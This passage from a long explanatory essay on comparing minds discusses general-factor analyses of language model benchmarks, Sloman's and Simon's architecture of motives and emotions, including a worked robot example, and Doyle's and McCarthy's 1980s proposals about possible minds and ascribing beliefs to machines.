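Human abilities do go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single "general intelligence", which he called g, contributes to performance on all of them. Psychologists still argue about the cause, but the pattern is among the best-supported findings in their field.

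To measure it, researchers give many subjects the same set of tests, put the scores on a common scale, and find the weighted total on which the subjects differ most. Statisticians call this the first principal component. With five tests, this component would account for about a fifth of the variance, a measure of how much scores differ, if the tests were uncorrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60% as the usual share for humans.

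Researchers have recently applied such methods to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. The models take the place of the people, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, take the place of the tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) notes that the analogy is mathematical, not cognitive. A common factor in the scores does not show that the models think as people do.

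*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that accounts for 65.6% of the variance in results, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. In the illustration with strong and weak systems, one common factor would account for about 68%, so a factor this large is compatible with many pairs of systems that nobody can rank. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh also found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

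Krakauer's figure of 90% is higher than Ilić and Gignac's, but it comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so his general score is close to a plain average. The complaint about weights is weaker when scores rise and fall together this closely, because most reasonable weights then give nearly the same ranking.

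Progress over time explains some of the common factor's 90% share, but far from all of it. Later models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that runs from 2023 to 2025 will show strong correlations between benchmarks even if models released in the same month have quite different strengths. Krakauer corrected for this by comparing each model's score with the score expected from its release date. The share fell to 77%, and all ten correlations between the benchmarks stayed positive.

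His evidence that the factor has since weakened is more limited. On four of the benchmarks, he found a share of 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% for models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. But the later group had only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. Scores also bunch together near the top of a benchmark, which lowers correlations whatever the models are like. When he added the models to the sample one at a time, the share stayed above 90%.

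Krakauer also subtracted the general factor. Seven of the ten correlations then turned negative, and the average was −0.24, which he took as a sign of specialised abilities that the general factor conceals. The average is weak evidence for that, because with five nearly equal weights, the remainders for each model must add up to about zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, their average correlation has to be about −0.25 for any set of models. The pattern of individual pairs is more informative, since competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

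The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. According to *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), a single ability explains almost all the differences between models on two benchmarks that each cover a broad range of tasks. A test that averages over many skills is bound to agree well with a general score. A single ability explains much less on three narrower benchmarks, which test multi-step reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

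### Uneven profiles

Benchmarks mostly test what language models are built to do. Tests taken from human psychology cover more abilities, and the models' results on them are much less even. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human ability into ten areas, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a hierarchy of abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each area counts for 10% of the total score.

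OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 earned the full ten points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine for knowledge, four for working memory, and none for storing new long-term memories. Later models may have a different profile. We would describe a person who could do university mathematics but could not remember anything new from one day to the next as a neurological patient, not as 57% of an adult.

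The total also depends on how the areas are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that a simple average lets exceptional strength in one area hide a complete absence in another. GPT-5 would get zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that although the theory of human abilities originated independently of AI, somebody had to adapt the tests to machines and choose the weights, and those decisions need to be disclosed.

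Minds with uneven profiles can sometimes still be ranked. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten areas, so it outranks GPT-4 in the partial order without any weighting of the areas. The educated adult also outranks GPT-5, but largely because the scale sets the adult's level as the maximum in each area, so a machine gets no credit for knowing more than any adult does. Without that ceiling, GPT-5 would be ahead in breadth of knowledge and behind in long-term memory, and neither would outrank the other.

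### Do the results carry over to minds built differently?

A defender of Sloman can reply that all these models belong to one small region of his space of possible minds. They have similar architectures, their training texts overlap, and their developers aim at the same benchmarks. A common factor within such a group is weak evidence about systems built in other ways.

This is correct as a point about statistics, because a correlation depends on the population measured. People who are quick at arithmetic may also tend to be good at finding their way. Adding a thousand pocket calculators and a thousand homing pigeons to the sample would make the correlation negative without changing anyone's abilities.

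One explanation of the common factor also supports the reply. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that test scores will correlate if each test draws on many small processes and different tests share some of them, even if no single general ability exists. On this account the factor depends on overlap, so it should be strong among systems whose tests draw on the same processes, and weak or absent in a mixture of systems that solve the same problems by different means.

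The evidence on language models is only a weak test of that prediction. Models trained to reason at length differ somewhat from earlier ones, but the general factor hardly shrank when Krakauer's sample included them, so a modest change of design is not enough to eliminate it. Krakauer also mentions evidence for a general factor in mice, which shows that the pattern is not peculiar to people or to programs trained on human text. But that factor comes from comparing mice with other mice, so it does not put mice and people on one scale. Likewise, the human factor does not put people and language models on one scale.

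A direct comparison between people and models supports the reply better. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a test of spatial working memory in which the subject opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens, avoiding boxes already ruled out. People found it hard to remember their earlier moves, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of them. The models had the full record throughout, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a text description accompanied the picture, though the text added no new information about the state of the game.

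On a test of abstract patterns, people did better with figures than with strings of symbols, while the models did better with text. A single number could not predict both results, since switching from figures to text makes the task harder for people but easier for models. The human samples were tiny, with eleven people for the boxes and nine for the symbol patterns, and the human score for figures came from an earlier study. A critic could also argue that the models struggle with seeing rather than thinking, since the best of them matched or beat people on the text versions of all the tests. Sloman would probably not have accepted that argument, because he treated perception as part of the mind's architecture.

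None of these studies gave the same tests to many kinds of system, such as language models, chess programs, robots, mice and people. Familiar cases still suggest that Sloman was right to reject a single scale. A chess program can beat any human player but cannot answer a question about the weather, and a honeybee can find its way back to a hive but cannot play chess.

Sloman's claim was about every behaving system that could exist, including such specialists, and over that range his rejection of a single scale holds. A defender of the single scale can reasonably exclude the specialists and claim only that general-purpose systems fall into one order. This is close to the truth for language models of different generations, but the order results partly from the exclusion. Developers try to make each new model better at a wide range of tasks, so they favour systems whose abilities improve together,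 which is part of the reason a sample of their products will show a strong common factor. A general score is still a good first guide to which of two language models is more capable, especially if one is several years older.

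## How did motives and emotions come into the architecture of a robot's mind?

The abilities compared so far, such as planning and recalling facts, don't explain why a system uses one of them rather than another at a given moment, or why it stops partway through. Sloman's 1978 sketch of a mind included a store of motives, and in the 1980s he worked out what else a mind needs if it has many motives and little time. He concluded that a robot with such a mind would be capable of emotional states even if nobody had designed it to have them.

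### Simon's interrupt system

Sloman credited the key idea to Herbert Simon, who co-created the General Problem Solver. Simon wrote *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) in reply to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had named three features of human thinking that no program had: it is part of a process of growth, it is bound up with feelings, and it nearly always serves several motives at once. Simon addressed feelings and multiple motives, and left growth for another paper.

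The programs of the time did look single-minded. In Simon's example, a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street calls a smaller program for walking one block, which calls for alternating left and right steps until the corner. Every step serves the goal of reaching the 1400 block. A person on the same walk might stop because of hunger or a sudden movement at the edge of their vision.

Simon first showed how a system can manage several goals without interruptions. It can keep them in a queue and finish with one before starting the next, as long as it has rules for when to stop. It might stop when it has reached the goal, come close enough, run out of time, or tried everything it knows. One action can also serve several goals. A gentleman who wants dinner also wants to wear a dinner jacket and to have obtained the beef legally, and Simon saw no need to single out one of these as the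 real goal.

A queue is enough in a mild environment if the creature's needs take up a small part of its time and each need arises early enough. An animal has to get hungry while it still has the reserves to look for food. But some events require an immediate response, and an animal that finishes its meal before attending to a predator won't survive. Simon therefore added an interrupt system. A process has to monitor continuously for urgent needs while other programs run, and it must be able to stop the current program and start another. It responds to signs of danger such as loud noises, to bodily needs that have passed a threshold, and to memories that arouse anxiety.

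Simon identified emotion with this interruption. A sudden, intense stimulus changes brain activity, arouses the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action, and leads people to report feelings. He thought the change in the brain came first, because animals still display emotion normally after losing many of the nerve connections between brain and body. He then largely set aside bodily arousal and feelings.

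Simon's theory explains why a beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a practised cyclist can do both and is calmer about it. On Simon's account, being in company is more emotional than working alone because other people are the least predictable part of anyone's surroundings. The theory doesn't predict whether people become more or less emotional in company as they grow up, because they get better at anticipating others but also learn to notice more signals that call for an interruption. Simon relied on common observation for his answer, which was that emotion in company rises through adolescence and then slowly declines.

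Interruptions usually help, as when a trained soldier hears an aircraft and starts a sequence of useful actions. But Simon noted that a persistent stimulus can keep interrupting the response it triggered, so that no organised response develops. Simon treated this as a special case, while Sloman built his theory of emotion around something very similar.

### Motives and what produces them

In *Why robots will have emotions*, presented at an AI conference in Vancouver, Sloman and Monica Croucher (1981) described emotions as complex processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact. In their account, one motive sets off processes such as making a plan, and these are disturbed when something fulfils or violates another motive. The fulfilment or violation may be imaginary, so a daydream about a prize can disturb someone's work as much as news of a real one. They argued that one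 must understand motives before emotions, and that this leads to a study of the architecture of the whole mind.

The argument depends mostly on a few facts about an agent's situation. Luc Beaudoin and Sloman, then working together at Birmingham, collected them in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (1991) from Simon's paper, the 1981 paper and Sloman's other work. People have many motives that do not derive from a single supreme goal. They cannot think about all of these at once, or be in two places at once. Their knowledge is incomplete, and events outside their control sometimes happen too fast for them to consider the consequences. They must therefore be interruptible, but they could not function if everything interrupted them.

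A motive generator is a mechanism that produces a new motive when certain conditions arise. For example, a parent has a lasting disposition to protect a child, rather than a separate wish for each accident the child might have. When the child climbs on a chair, this disposition produces the motive to go and hold the chair. Beaudoin and Sloman also describe motive comparators, which help select between motives, and motives about how to think, such as a preference for solving urgent problems quickly.

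With generators, a system can have motives that do not serve a higher goal. The General Problem Solver created each subgoal to help reach the goal above it. A generator, however, can produce a motive unrelated to anything the system is doing, and two generators can produce motives that conflict. There may be no higher goal to settle the conflict, so the system needs other ways to choose.

### Insistence, importance, urgency and intensity

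In *Motives, mechanisms and emotions* (1987), Sloman distinguished a motive's insistence, meaning its power to get attention, from its importance and urgency. Ordinary talk of a "strong" desire conflates these properties. Beaudoin and Sloman restated and extended the distinctions.

A motive can be important because it serves another important motive or because it matters to the agent in itself, as a moral principle might. A means to a very important end may have little importance if there are other ways to reach it. Urgency depends on time and takes two forms. One comes from a deadline, as when someone has fifteen minutes to catch a train. The other comes from a loss that grows with delay, as when a student loses five points for each day an essay is late. Urgency doesn't always increase with time. A gardener who has missed the season for planting seeds can wait for the next one.

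Insistence is a quick, rough estimate of importance and urgency. It has to be quick because a careful assessment would use the attention that the estimate is meant to save. A ringing telephone has high insistence even when the call turns out to be an advertisement, while a tax return due in three months may be important but rarely come to mind.

Intensity is how vigorously the system pursues a motive. *Start Your EM(otion En)gine* (2023), a survey of emotion models for video game characters, includes intensity in its summary of Sloman's theory. But it describes a motive's power to interrupt as proportional to urgency alone, omitting importance. It also omits the possibility that a rough estimate is too high or too low, which much of Sloman's account of emotion depends on.

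The estimate feeds a filter. If a new motive's insistence is above the filter's threshold, the system stops to consider the motive; otherwise the motive waits. The threshold varies, and should be higher when the current task is important and urgent. When a motive passes the filter, the system assesses it properly and may adopt, postpone or reject it.

Even a careful assessment may not produce a complete ranking. Beaudoin and Sloman give the example of one goal that serves a person's health and another that serves their friendships. Each goal might have a score on its own scale, but there is no common scale for comparing them. They add that people's preferences can be circular. Suppose someone chooses a run over a film, a film over dinner with friends, and dinner with friends over a run. No set of scores could produce those choices, because each option would have to score higher than itself.

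A critic could reply that the person changed their mind between choices, and Beaudoin and Sloman allow that such orderings may depend heavily on context. The point about separate scales is more secure, and it makes the motives within one mind resemble Archive and Courier in the last section, neither of which outranked the other. An agent that cannot rank its motives still has to act, and it can do so for non-numerical reasons. For example, a committee member who refuses to tolerate unfair discrimination can oppose a proposal on that ground without calculating how bad the discrimination is.

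### A burst pipe and a missing dog

In an invented example, a household robot is sealing a burst pipe. Insistence runs from 0 to 1, and while the robot works, its filter has a threshold of 0.6. One motive generator monitors the battery and another the family's dog.

| Minute | New motive | Insistence | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Recharge the battery, now at 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 | The filter blocks the motive, and the robot goes on working. |
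| 5 | Find the dog, which has left its basket | 0.8 | 0.6 | The motive gets through. The robot stops, finds the garden gate open and phones the owner, who goes out to search. |
| 7, 8, 10 and 11 | Find the dog | 0.8 | 0.6 | The motive gets through each time. The robot concludes again that it has done all it can, and returns to the pipe. |
| 12 | Find the dog | 0.8 | 0.9 | Water has come close to an electric socket, so the threshold has risen. The filter blocks the motive. |

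At minute 2 the filter rightly keeps the motive to recharge from interrupting the repair, because recharging can wait. If the battery level falls further, the generator can produce the same motive again with a higher insistence.

The event at minute 5 is only an interruption. The robot records its progress on the pipe, considers the new motive, acts on it and goes back to work. If the dog had been asleep under the table, the robot would have lost a few seconds, and the motive would have disappeared.

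From minute 7 the robot keeps returning to a problem it has already dealt with as well as it can. The generator uses a crude rule, such as "if the dog is out of sight, set insistence to 0.8", which doesn't take into account what the robot has since decided. If each return takes thirty seconds, the robot loses two of the next five minutes. In Sloman's theory this is an emotional state, which in a person we would call worry. Beaudoin and Sloman explain that a motive may keep diverting attention even after the agent has assessed and rejected it.

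At minute 12 nothing disturbs the robot, but its emotional state continues. The theory defines an emotional state by the tendency of certain motives and thoughts to get through the filter, and a tendency can exist without having any effect. Beaudoin and Sloman give the example of a person in love, whose thoughts keep turning to the beloved except when a demanding task keeps them out. We would still say that this person is in love during a difficult exam.

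The line between an emotion and an interruption is still not very clear. If a tendency to get through the filter were enough to make a motive an emotion, the motive at minute 5 would be one too. It seems more faithful to the theory to require that the motive still tend to get through after the system has dealt with it. But a patient who has decided not to scratch an itch may find that the urge keeps coming back, and few people would call an itch an emotion. Beaudoin later used the word "perturbance" for this kind of loss of control over one's thinking, and applied it to worry and obsession as well as to emotional episodes. That term fits the mechanism better than "emotion" does.

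### The robot nursery

Sloman described a test case in an unpublished manuscript of 1986, and five years later Beaudoin and Sloman specified it in detail. A robot nursemaid looks after robot babies in a nursery with ditches around the edge. Babies can fall into a ditch, run out of battery, become ill or injure one another. Overcrowding turns some babies into thugs, who have to spend time alone until they stop behaving that way. There is one recharging point and an infirmary that works well for only three babies at a time.

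The nursemaid cannot move. It depends on simpler robots, the nannies, which patrol the nursery, report what they see and carry out orders. Each report of a problem comes with a number for its intensity, which a nanny works out by a simple rule. For a baby near a ditch, the number rises as the distance shrinks. (Despite its name, this number serves as the basis for insistence, not as a measure of how vigorously the nursemaid acts.)

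In a short scenario that illustrates the design, the nursemaid detects at time 12 that one area holds four babies, one more than is safe, and gives this problem an intensity of 3. At time 14 a nanny reports that a baby's battery is low, a problem with an intensity of 4. The nursemaid orders a nanny to move a baby out of the crowded area and starts planning what to do about the battery. At time 16 it infers that an older baby has disappeared. This signal has an intensity of 5 and interrupts the planning.

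The nursemaid asks every nanny for a view of its area and makes a note to start a search if the baby does not turn up. It then returns to the battery problem. Sending the baby to the recharging point would overcrowd that area, so it has another baby moved out first. Meanwhile a third baby's battery is running down, but the nursemaid ignores it. The missing baby still has not turned up, so the nursemaid sends a nanny to the one section not yet checked.

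By the standard used for the household robot, the nursemaid is interrupted but has no emotion. It deals with the missing baby, returns to its earlier problem, and does not come back to the loss until it has reason to act. To do this, it needs a record of what it has done about each motive, since several nannies may report the same problem many times. Beaudoin and Sloman include this record in the specification. They hoped to vary the filter, the assessment and the planning to see what emotional states would result.

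In October 1991 Beaudoin was still writing the program, so the paper contains a detailed specification and an imagined scenario but no experimental results. This is a real gap, because Sloman had long argued that a theory of mind should be tested with a working program. Still, the specified program would have to do more than several well-known programs of the time could. Pengi, by Philip Agre and David Chapman, played a fast arcade game by choosing among actions possible in its immediate surroundings. The nursemaid would also have to choose among problems in distant parts of the nursery and decide which to think about first.

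### A consequence of the design

Sloman put the claim most compactly in a message to an internet discussion group. Sloman (1990), in *Emotions*, wrote that agents with limited resources and many changing motives, in a complex and largely unpredictable world, need "mechanisms which INCIDENTALLY are capable of generating emotional states". The steps behind this are roughly as follows:

1. Such an agent cannot give every new motive a full assessment as soon as it arises.
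2. It therefore needs a way to decide quickly which motives deserve attention.
3. A quick decision uses rough rules and incomplete information, so it will sometimes be wrong.
4. Some of these errors will let motives through again and again when the agent would do better to ignore them.
5. An agent in which motives have this tendency is in an emotional state.

A robot could have emotions without anyone adding an emotion module, much as an operating system can thrash. When too many programs compete for too little memory, the system may spend most of its time moving data in and out and hardly any on useful work, which programmers call thrashing. No part of the system is designed to produce it, so programmers can't cure it by finding and deleting a routine.

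This argument supports a weaker claim than the title of the 1981 paper. A factory robot with one task and a closed environment doesn't meet the conditions, and a robot that does meet them is capable of emotional states but may seldom be in one. Faster hardware would also weaken the argument's first step, because a robot that could fully assess each motive within a millisecond would have less need for a rough filter. Beaudoin and Sloman reply that technology can reduce an agent's limits but never remove them. An agent certainly can't be in two places at once, but that limit forces it to choose between actions, whereas in Sloman's theory, emotions arise from competition for attention.

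A designer could also try to improve the filter by having the household robot list the motives it had already dealt with and block them for an hour. Motives about the dog would stop interrupting the robot, but it might also ignore a bark at the back door. To tell new evidence from the old problem, the filter would have to examine each motive more closely, which would use up some of the attention it is meant to protect. Making the robot harder to distract therefore tends to make it slower to notice change, and Sloman's prediction is most plausible where both distraction and delay would do serious harm.

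The psychologists Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) offered the main alternative. They counted their own theory, Simon's, and Sloman and Croucher's among the "conflict theories" of emotion, in which emotions accompany interruptions and clashes between goals. But their theory gave the mind a special signalling system for emotion. When the prospects of a plan change sharply, a signal puts the mind into one of about five modes (happiness, sadness, anxiety, anger or disgust), and each mode favours certain courses of action. On this view, the purpose of emotions is to manage the change from one phase of activity to the next.

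Beaudoin and Sloman objected that such changes are common in everyday life and that few of them are emotional. People often revise their plans as they learn more. They argued that requiring the goal to be important doesn't solve the problem, because people can also revise very important plans without emotion. They preferred to assign a purpose to the filter and to treat emotions as states that a system with such a filter can fall into. *Start Your EM(otion En)gine* misses this distinction when it says that emotion serves a functional purpose in Sloman's theory.

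The idea that emotions arise in the course of other activity had wider support. *Analysis of a model of emotions*, a study of the program ACRES, which follows the psychologist Nico Frijda's theory, observes that it is hard to imagine a program that does nothing except be emotional. Emotions should come about while the program carries out some other task. This supports only part of Sloman's claim, because Oatley and Johnson-Laird could agree with it and still keep their signalling system.

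### Feelings, bodies and simpler robots

Many readers will think the theory leaves out the most important thing, which is whether the household robot feels worried when it keeps returning to the missing dog. In his 1990 message, Sloman distinguished having an emotion from feeling it, and said that feeling requires extra mechanisms for self-monitoring. A robot without them could be in an emotional state without noticing, much as people sometimes learn from a friend that they have been anxious all week. Self-monitoring would let the robot report the state and take it into account. Someone who thinks feeling is more than self-monitoring will not accept this answer, and the argument about filters is not relevant to that disagreement.

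A second objection is that emotions involve the body. Sloman partly agreed. A robot with the full range of human emotions, including nausea and being startled, would need a body like ours or a simulation of the way our bodies affect our brains. But he thought that an intelligence with almost no body could, if it had the right architecture, feel excitement at an approaching mathematical discovery and sorrow when it fails. Simon's evidence that emotional displays survive damage to the nerves gives this view some support. The animals had grown up with working bodies, however, so the evidence doesn't show that a mind could have emotions without ever having had a body.

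The theory also explains some emotions better than others. Simon admitted in a footnote that his account probably could not explain the intense emotion people feel while listening to music, which doesn't come from interruption. Sloman's version has similar difficulty with quiet contentment, in which nothing seems to compete for attention. His version works best for worry, infatuation and grief. Being startled is also hard to explain, because it happens before any motive has reached a filter. Sloman later gave it a place of its own in a scheme with three layers.

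In a 1996 paper, Ian Wright, Sloman and Beaudoin used grief as their test case. *More about the significance of mental perturbance* quotes an assessment of the paper by Margaret Boden, Sloman's former colleague at Sussex. In her view, the three had added an account of "what sort of information-processing system a mind must be" to have such emotions, though she did not think they were the first to describe grief or the complexity of love. Sloman had defended this kind of explanation, which shows how something is possible, in 1978.

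Roboticists often use much simpler designs. Ronald Arkin writes in *Moving Up the Food Chain* that most of them are pragmatic about the word "emotion" and ask what emotions, however defined, let a robot do that an unemotional one cannot. One robot he describes has six legs and behaviour modelled on the praying mantis. It stores three numbers, for hunger, fear and sex drive. Hunger and sex drive rise steadily with time, hunger twice as fast, and each returns to zero when the robot touches an object of the right colour. Fear jumps from zero to a high value when a green object, which represents a predator, comes into view, and returns to zero when the object is gone.

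These numbers improve the robot's behaviour. In one trial it stayed still while a predator was in view, then went to its prey. After eating, it ignored the food and moved towards a mate. But according to Sloman's theory, the robot has no emotions. It has no plans to interrupt and never assesses a motive, so a motive cannot return after the robot has rejected it. Its fear is a number that changes how strongly it reacts to green objects. Sloman saw nothing wrong with using simple models to entertain people, but he denied that being entertaining made them plausible models of human or animal emotion.

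Arkin and Sloman were partly answering different questions. Arkin wanted reliable robots, and his three numbers are a simple way to let a robot's needs affect what it does. He also asked what emotions are good for. On Sloman's theory, the benefit comes from being able to interrupt and filter, and emotions are a side effect of that ability.

### What different designs can want

The work on motives added another way to distinguish designs for minds, by what they are able to want. This depends partly on what they can represent. Sloman's article *Towards a grammar of emotions* (1982) begins with a question he liked to ask his students: could a goldfish long for its mother? It would need to represent its mother, believe that she is not nearby, represent the possibility of being close to her, and desire that possibility. Biologists would have to find out whether goldfish can do any of this, but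 they can use the analysis to decide what to look for.

A thermostat fails the test because it cannot represent a warmer room as a possibility. Arkin's robot has three drives and cannot want anything that its designers did not connect to a colour. The nursemaid, as specified, could want a particular baby to be in a particular place, because it has descriptions of babies and places. A machine's possible motives therefore depend on whether it can use structured descriptions or only quantities, the contrast drawn earlier.

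Designs also differ in what happens when wants conflict. In Arkin's robot, the strength of each drive changes how strongly the robot reacts to what it sees, and the robot keeps no record of the drive that lost. The nursemaid can compare two problems, postpone one, and later resume its earlier thinking about it. A person can do this too, and can also reject a wish completely but have it return ten minutes later. Differences like these may not show up in a test of ability. Two robots could score the same at sealing pipes when nothing else needs attention, but behave very differently when another problem arises, such as the dog getting out.

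If this argument is right, a mind's capacity for emotion depends on where it lies in Sloman's space of possible minds. Beaudoin and Sloman write in a footnote that there may be a "subspace of possible architectures" that permit emotional states. Any design with many independent motives, too little attention for all of them, and a fast but fallible filter would be capable of such states. This would be one of the general rules that the map needs, and the map would not have to record emotion as a separate mechanism.

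## Who else in the 1980s proposed to study all possible minds?

Jon Doyle, a research associate at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar proposal before Sloman's 1984 one. His report, finished in February 1982, proposed a science of all possible minds. Over the next few years, three better-known researchers, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Valentino Braitenberg, each dealt with part of the same question. They disagreed about what counts as a mind, and Minsky argued that intelligent minds will differ less than one might think.

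### Doyle's definition of a mind

Doyle (1982), in *The Foundations of Psychology*, complained that introductions to cognitive science described a mixture of AI and psychology with some philosophy, linguistics and neuroscience thrown in, which he called "a recipe for a stew". He wanted the field to have its own aim, and wrote that "Cognitive science is the study of all possible minds." Psychologists would then study the minds that humans have, and AI researchers would look for interesting minds that computers can have.

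Doyle defined minds as "narrowly realized theories". He used "theory" to mean a precise description of how something is organised. One of his examples is a machine that sells soda for ten cents and accepts five-cent and ten-cent coins. The whole theory of this machine fits in a small table.

| State | On receiving a nickel | On receiving a dime |
|---|---|---|
| S0: nothing paid | Go to S5 | Deliver a soda and stay in S0 |
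| S5: five cents paid | Deliver a soda and go to S0 | Deliver a soda, return a nickel and go to S0 |

Anything that fits this description realises the theory, whether it is a machine full of gears or one with a chip.

The realisation is narrow if the description refers only to what happens inside the machine. Read literally, the table does not meet this condition because it mentions sodas. An ordinary soda machine only sends a signal that opens the jaws of the dispenser. If the rack is empty, the customer gets nothing, and the machine returns to S0 as if it had made a sale. Doyle therefore replaced the soda with the signal. "Nickel" needs replacing too, since a metal disc of the right size would have the same effect.

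Doyle had two reasons for insisting on narrowness. First, philosophers wanted theories that predict behaviour, and what people do depends on what they believe, true or not. A programmer who thinks a program has a bug will look for it even if there is none. Second, AI researchers wanted machines that could revise their own beliefs, and such a machine has only its present state to work with. Doyle had worked on programs of this kind, which follow rules such as "if you believe it is a weekday, and do not believe it is a holiday, believe that the bank is open". When the program learns that it is a holiday, it can drop the belief about the bank without any access to the bank.

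### Sorting minds by structure

Doyle wanted to sort minds into classes whose members have the same structure. Two structures are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their parts preserves every relation between the parts. The soda machine with gears and the one with a chip are isomorphic because both have two states and the same coins cause the same changes of state. A machine that charges fifteen cents needs a third state, for ten cents paid, so it belongs to another class.

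One structure can also be a more detailed version of another. Suppose a soda machine keeps count of its sales. It has many states, such as "nothing paid, 41 sold" and "five cents paid, 41 sold", but ignoring the count leaves only the two states of the simple machine. Mathematicians call a simplification that preserves the moves between states a homomorphism. Doyle thought that a general human psychology simplifies an individual's psychology in this way.

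This helps with Yampolskiy's endless series of minds that differ only in their favourite number, because they are all detailed versions of one general psychology that leaves the number unspecified. The mathematics also rules out some simplifications. If one keeps the sales count and ignores the coins, a nickel will sometimes raise the count and sometimes not, for reasons the simplified machine leaves out. But the mathematics does not show which simplifications are worth making. For example, recording only whether the number of sales is odd or even is a valid homomorphism, but an uninteresting one.

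Doyle proposed four dimensions for classifying minds. The first is the kinds of parts they have, such as beliefs and desires in one theory or Freud's ego and id in another. The second is complexity, which ranges from the soda machine to Leo Tolstoy. The third is whether a mind has only one possible next state at each moment or several. The fourth is whether a mechanical procedure could carry out everything the mind does. Doyle did not work out the classification itself, and these dimensions are more abstract than Sloman's divisions between mechanisms.

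### Minds that physics rules out

The dimension of mechanical procedures matters because Doyle wanted to include minds that could not exist in our universe. One example is a mind that knows every true sentence about the whole numbers and accepts no false ones. Logicians have proved that no Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, could produce exactly those sentences. According to Church's thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any mechanical procedure, so no other computer could produce them either.

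Doyle thought Church's thesis was probably a fact about our universe, like the laws of physics, and not a truth of logic. The logician Robin Gandy had outlined a way to derive it from physical laws. If those laws had been different, there might have been machines that knew all of arithmetic, and Doyle thought excluding them would be "nothing but chauvinism".

Doyle also argued that a theory of mind can describe an ideal, even an unattainable one. A perfect weightlifter could lift a barbell of any weight. The laws of physics make this impossible, but the idea still makes sense, and people can measure real lifters against it. He saw no reason to treat a provable limit on thinking differently from a provable limit on lifting.

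Doyle's last argument was that a general problem is sometimes easier than a special case. The prime number theorem describes how prime numbers thin out among larger whole numbers, but mathematicians prove it most easily with complex numbers. Studying impossible minds might likewise teach us something about ordinary ones. Doyle gave no example, and he admitted that studying all possible minds might yield "only sour grapes".

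Sloman's work on motives provides an example that supports Doyle's wish to include ideal minds. A mind with unlimited speed would not need Sloman's rough filter for motives, so comparing ourselves with it suggests that some of our emotions come from our limits. The example requires only a mind without limits on speed, not one that solves problems no Turing machine could solve.

Doyle admitted that his definition, which counts any object with an accurate internal description as a mind, makes the universe a mind whose psychology is the laws of physics. The American economy is also a mind under this definition, and so is *Hamlet* together with a correct analysis of the play. Doyle had mixed feelings about this, but he argued that researchers would draw distinctions as soon as they started work, and that a science needs to include pointless minds to explain what makes them pointless.

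The first reply is fair, but it means the definition explains very little. Learning that a mouse and an economy are both minds doesn't help anyone understand how they differ. Sloman's neutral term "behaving system" allows equally broad comparisons without calling an economy a mind.

Doyle revised the report as *The Foundations of Psychology* (1991). He kept the definition and the argument about physics but gave the task to a different science, changing the start of the key sentence from "Cognitive science is" to "Rational psychology is". The new name follows "rational mechanics", the study of motion and forces by mathematical reasoning. It suited the proposal better because most cognitive scientists studied human beings.

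### McCarthy's little minds

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, wanted to know when people are right to use words like "thinks" and "wants" about machines, but he did not propose a science of all possible minds. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983), a draft for the magazine *Psychology Today*, begins with a customer's remark about a machine that "thinks I'm overdrawn" because it does not yet know about yesterday's deposit.

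He rewrote the article over the summer. In a July version, *The Little Minds of Thinking Machines* (1983), he took the view that machines can have some mental qualities to some extent, rather than simply having or lacking them. He wrote that machines "have and will have varied little minds".

McCarthy's simplest example was the control of an electric blanket. The manufacturer's instructions warned that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and let the bed get cold. McCarthy approved of this wording. He held that the control can have three beliefs, namely that the room is too hot, too cold or all right. It cannot believe that it is a thermostat, because nothing in its structure or behaviour would justify ascribing that belief to it. His general rule was to ascribe no more to a machine than its structure and behaviour warrant.

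He knew that nobody needs the word "think" to understand a thermostat. He replied that leaving out such easy cases is like starting the number system at two because a person with one thing or none doesn't need to count. Mathematicians find that the system works better with zero and one included.

The benefit comes with machines that most users do not understand. McCarthy imagined a climate controller that knows what temperature each member of a family prefers and finds compromises. Someone in an uncomfortable room might guess that the controller has confused them with Grandpa, has forgotten what they like, or is trying to help but has a stuck valve. Each guess suggests a different remedy, and a child could make any of them without reading the manual. In the August draft, *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he gave the principle behind such guesses: "It will do what it thinks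 will achieve its goals."

The blanket control on the radiator also shows what Doyle meant by narrowness. The room is cold, but the control acts on its own reading. Doyle would describe the control by that reading alone, while McCarthy's description also mentions the room, which the person in the cold bed needs to know about.

McCarthy's method is of limited use for comparing architectures, though. One climate controller might keep a separate record for each person, while another might combine everyone's preferences in a single formula. Both could treat a visitor as if he were Grandpa, and someone using McCarthy's method would ascribe the same belief to both.

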